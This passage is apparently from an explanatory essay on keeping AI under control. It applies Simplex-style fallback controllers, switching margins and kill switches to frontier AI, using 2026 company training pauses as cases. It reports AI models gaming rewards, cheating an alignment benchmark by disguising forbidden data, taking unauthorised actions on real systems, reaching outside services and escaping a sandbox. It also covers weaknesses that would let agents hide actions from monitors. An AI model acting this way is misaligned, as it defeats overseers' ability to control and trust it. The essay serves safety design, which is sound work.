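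So a weaker model can usefully help align its successor. But a gap of two points is tiny, and the early model had already received some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same kind of audit score that measured its success, so some of the gain may not carry over to the model's behaviour outside the audit.

In all these trials, people had already named the faults and chosen how to measure them. An agent can't work towards a better score on a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether agents could do alignment research that has no reliable score.

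The agents also did not try hard to escape detection. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in some it disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. The agents, the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If they shared a blind spot, the true number of cases would be higher than 39.

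The agents could also try many ideas because each took only half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and agents could test far fewer fixes for those in the same time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. In the error calculation, the share corrected each round would fall while the error kept growing as fast as before.

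## Keep a simple safeguard that can take over

Every overseer described so far can fail, and the error calculation showed that one can work for six rounds and then fail in the seventh. When engineers can't prove that a complicated controller is safe, they often add a much simpler one that can take over in time.

### Two programs that sort a list

Lui Sha described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow, simple program sorts every list correctly, but can't prove the same of a fast, complicated one. For 1,000 names, the slow program makes about 500,000 comparisons and the fast one about 10,000. The computer runs the fast program first, then makes 999 more comparisons to check that the names are in order. If they aren't, it sorts them with the slow program.

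As long as the fast program can rearrange names but not lose or alter them, the final list is always right and is usually ready quickly. This is true whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, sees the design as a general way to combine two algorithms, with the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha also questioned the common belief that building several different versions of a program makes a system more robust. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on his, gives the usual formula for the chance of getting through a mission of length t without a failure:

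R(t) = e^(−λt)

Suppose a program's failure rate λ is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort spent on getting it right. If λt = 0.1, where t is the length of a mission, the program fails on 9.5% of missions. If the same effort is split evenly among three different versions, each one's failure rate triples, and a majority vote among them fails on 16.7% of missions. But if half the effort goes into a fallback program a tenth as complex, λt for the fallback is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02, so it fails on 2% of missions.

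Voting works better when the programs are already very reliable. If the single version failed on 1% of missions, three versions voting together would fail on about 0.26%. Both voting figures assume that the versions make unrelated mistakes, but AI monitors with shared blind spots would make some of the same mistakes.

A control system can't undo a crash the way a computer can redo a bad sort, so it has to switch to the simple controller before the failure. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A monitor, called the decision module, lets the complex controller run while the system is inside this region. The monitor commonly switches at a margin inside the boundary, based on how fast the system can move and how long it is until the next check.

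### The last moment to switch

The 1 m pole shows how large the margin must be. With a motor that can accelerate the pivot at 2 m/s², the simple controller can recover a pole at rest from a tilt of up to 11.7°. For a moving pole, the same limit applies to z, the tilt plus the ratio of tilting speed to growth rate. Suppose a complex controller normally drives the cart, and the simple one starts to push 0.2 seconds after the monitor decides to switch.

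If the complex controller merely stops acting, the delay costs as much as the waiting time calculated earlier. It shrinks the limit by a factor of e^(3.13 × 0.2) = 1.87, so the monitor must switch by

11.7° / 1.87 = 6.3°

If the complex controller pushes the wrong way at full force, the push adds to gravity and the equation becomes

z′ = r · (z + 11.7°)

Now z + 11.7° grows by a factor of 1.87 during the delay, and it must not exceed 23.4° when the simple controller takes over. The monitor must switch by

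23.4° / 1.87 − 11.7° = 0.8°

Other delays give these limits:

| Switching delay | Complex controller stops acting | Complex controller pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10.0° | 8.3° |
| 0.1 s | 8.5° | 5.4° |
| 0.2 s | 6.3° | 0.8° |
| 0.25 s | 5.3° | No safe limit |

If the simple controller takes over more than 0.22 seconds (the pole's doubling time) after the monitor decides to switch, a full push the wrong way during that delay will make the pole impossible to save, even if it was upright and motionless at the start.

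A limit of 0.8° is safe but hardly useful, because ordinary wobbles would exceed it and the simple controller would be in control most of the time. A faster switch or a weaker complex controller would help. If the wiring limits the complex controller to half the motor's force but lets the simple one use all of it, the limit for a 0.2-second delay rises from 0.8° to 3.5°, and the longest workable delay rises from 0.22 to 0.35 seconds.

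Setting these limits requires knowing the recoverable region. If wear reduces the acceleration the motor can produce to 1.5 m/s², for example, the 6.3° limit should drop to 4.7°, and a monitor still set to 6.3° will switch too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the designers' description of this region constrains any safe switching rule.

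The monitor also has to decide when to hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it waits until the simple controller has had time to stabilise the system. Without this wait, control could keep switching between the two controllers, which could itself make the system unstable.

### Fighter aircraft and learning programs

Engineers call this kind of protection run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one example, Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. It doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or looking at something else.

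The US Air Force has flown the system on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the dive that followed. These are real emergencies in which a very simple controller took over from a far more capable one, though a count of rescues doesn't give a success rate.

Self-driving vehicles need a more elaborate monitor because the obstacles move. The one in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) repeatedly calculates everywhere the vehicle could soon be, and switches to a collision-avoiding controller if that area touches an obstacle or anywhere another vehicle could be. Some other designs check each command before carrying it out and keep a safe plan in reserve. If the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the safe plan, so a slow check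 reduces performance but not safety.

A "shield" does a similar job for programs that learn by trial and error. Suppose a program is learning to fill a 100-litre tank as cheaply as possible. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve takes 3 seconds to close. The shield starts to close the valve at 94 litres, even if the program would keep it open, and otherwise lets the program experiment. The program can then learn without the tank overflowing. But a shield protects only against dangers that somebody identified beforehand.

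### Conditions for a safe takeover

These designs work only under three conditions:

1. The designers know a safe state, and the simple controller can reach it.
2. The monitor sees the boundary coming while there is still time to switch.
3. The complex controller can't take away the simple one's power to act.

A pole meets the first two because people can write down its equation. No one knows a formula for the recoverable region of an AI that can use the internet, so developers have to guess where that region ends and leave a generous margin.

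The last condition can fail even without an opponent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the simple controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Unlike a faulty autopilot, an AI with hacking skills might look for such a weakness. A pilot can override Auto GCAS, which makes sense if people trust the pilot's judgement, but an overseer can't safely let an AI override its safeguard.

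The simple controller protects the aircraft without understanding the pilot or needing any of the complex controller's ability, which is encouraging for Millidge's idea. The closest equivalents in AI are stopping a model, rolling it back to an earlier version and restricting its tools.

### What the companies paused

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback at Anthropic. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and padding its answers with disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and continued from there. The saved version was the known safe state, at least with regard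 to those habits.

The larger pauses came later in the year:

| Company | What it paused | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | The largest run restarted on 28 August, but some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
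| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations, briefly its internal ones, and its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude models on real systems during tests | Evaluations and most training had resumed by 31 August, but some risky tasks had not |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
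| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of initial training for its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company | Planned start in January 2027 |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), the company began the August pause by stopping its research models from running code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

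After the September pause, training resumed without internet access. Like giving the pole's complex controller only half the motor's force, this reduces the damage a mistake can do before someone can respond. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

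A Simplex monitor is supposed to switch control before the system crosses a boundary, but in three of the four pauses, the companies acted after a model had crossed one. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic said that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its own incidents did. Its human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

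### From 2.5 hours to 35 seconds

The September incident included a switching delay. OpenAI's monitor detected that the model had reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

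In November the company described a new system in *Control Room*. Every research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it generates output. Once someone stops a job, further requests fail within 35 seconds. The job then gets no more output from the model, so stopping it doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown command. If Control Room breaks down, models stop as well. This design addresses the condition about authority, because a model gains nothing by crashing the safeguard.

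The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction. Under the rules it published in August, OpenAI aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. In the slowest case the rules allow, the model would keep running for about an hour. The monitor can now also order a stop itself, which could make the process much faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, nor any count of how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm.

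Anthropic has a safeguard that avoids the delay in some cases. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it recognises one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

It is less clear whether a capable model could get round such safeguards. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

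### A pause before anything goes wrong

Anthropic's November delay is different because the company says no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the extra time was mainly to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and improve alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

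Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make its successors more capable. He suggested that a law might begin with 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). The 14-day wait is the closest any company has come to the pause between rounds that Millidge recommends, because it applies even when nothing seems wrong. Whether it is long enough depends on what the tests can find in that time.

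Critics doubt that outsiders can check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides both when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as capabilities work, which has to wait, or safety work, which does not. This criticism doesn't show that the delay is fake, and the post accepts that something was postponed. But the company that loses time by pausing also decides whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing if a model outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

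### When stopping is not safe

A controller that stops acting is one of the two failures in the pole calculation. Stopping is safe only if the system stays safe without control. A training run can be stopped because a saved model doesn't get worse, but an aircraft still has to be flown. Auto GCAS therefore flies a manoeuvre instead of cutting the engine.

None of the four pauses took a released model away from its customers, so they provide little evidence about stopping an AI that other people rely on. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to plan its operating theatres. For the first few months, staff could return to the old method within an hour if the AI stopped. Five years later, the people who knew that method may have left. Stopping the AI would then be more dangerous than before, even though the AI itself would not be. The hospital would need to keep a fallback that can do the essential part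 of the job, such as ordinary scheduling software or a smaller model, and practise using it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. *Path to Astra* warns that the production monitor may sometimes stop legitimate work. If an agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another, stopping the agent leaves the money missing. Banks' databases avoid this by completing both steps or neither. Designers could require AI agents to work in similar units, so that a safe stopping point is always near.

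Restarting can also cause problems, as it did in an ordinary OpenAI outage. A protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the breaker was released, they all went through at once. This disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. A gradual restart, like the waiting time before a complex controller regains control, might have prevented the disruption.

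Copies running elsewhere are a harder problem because an off switch can't reach them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the research prototype involved because it controlled the weights. It also checks constantly for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Neither step would stop a copy on a thief's computer, or a model whose weights anyone can download. Protecting the weights, one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's delay, therefore also preserves the ability to stop the model.
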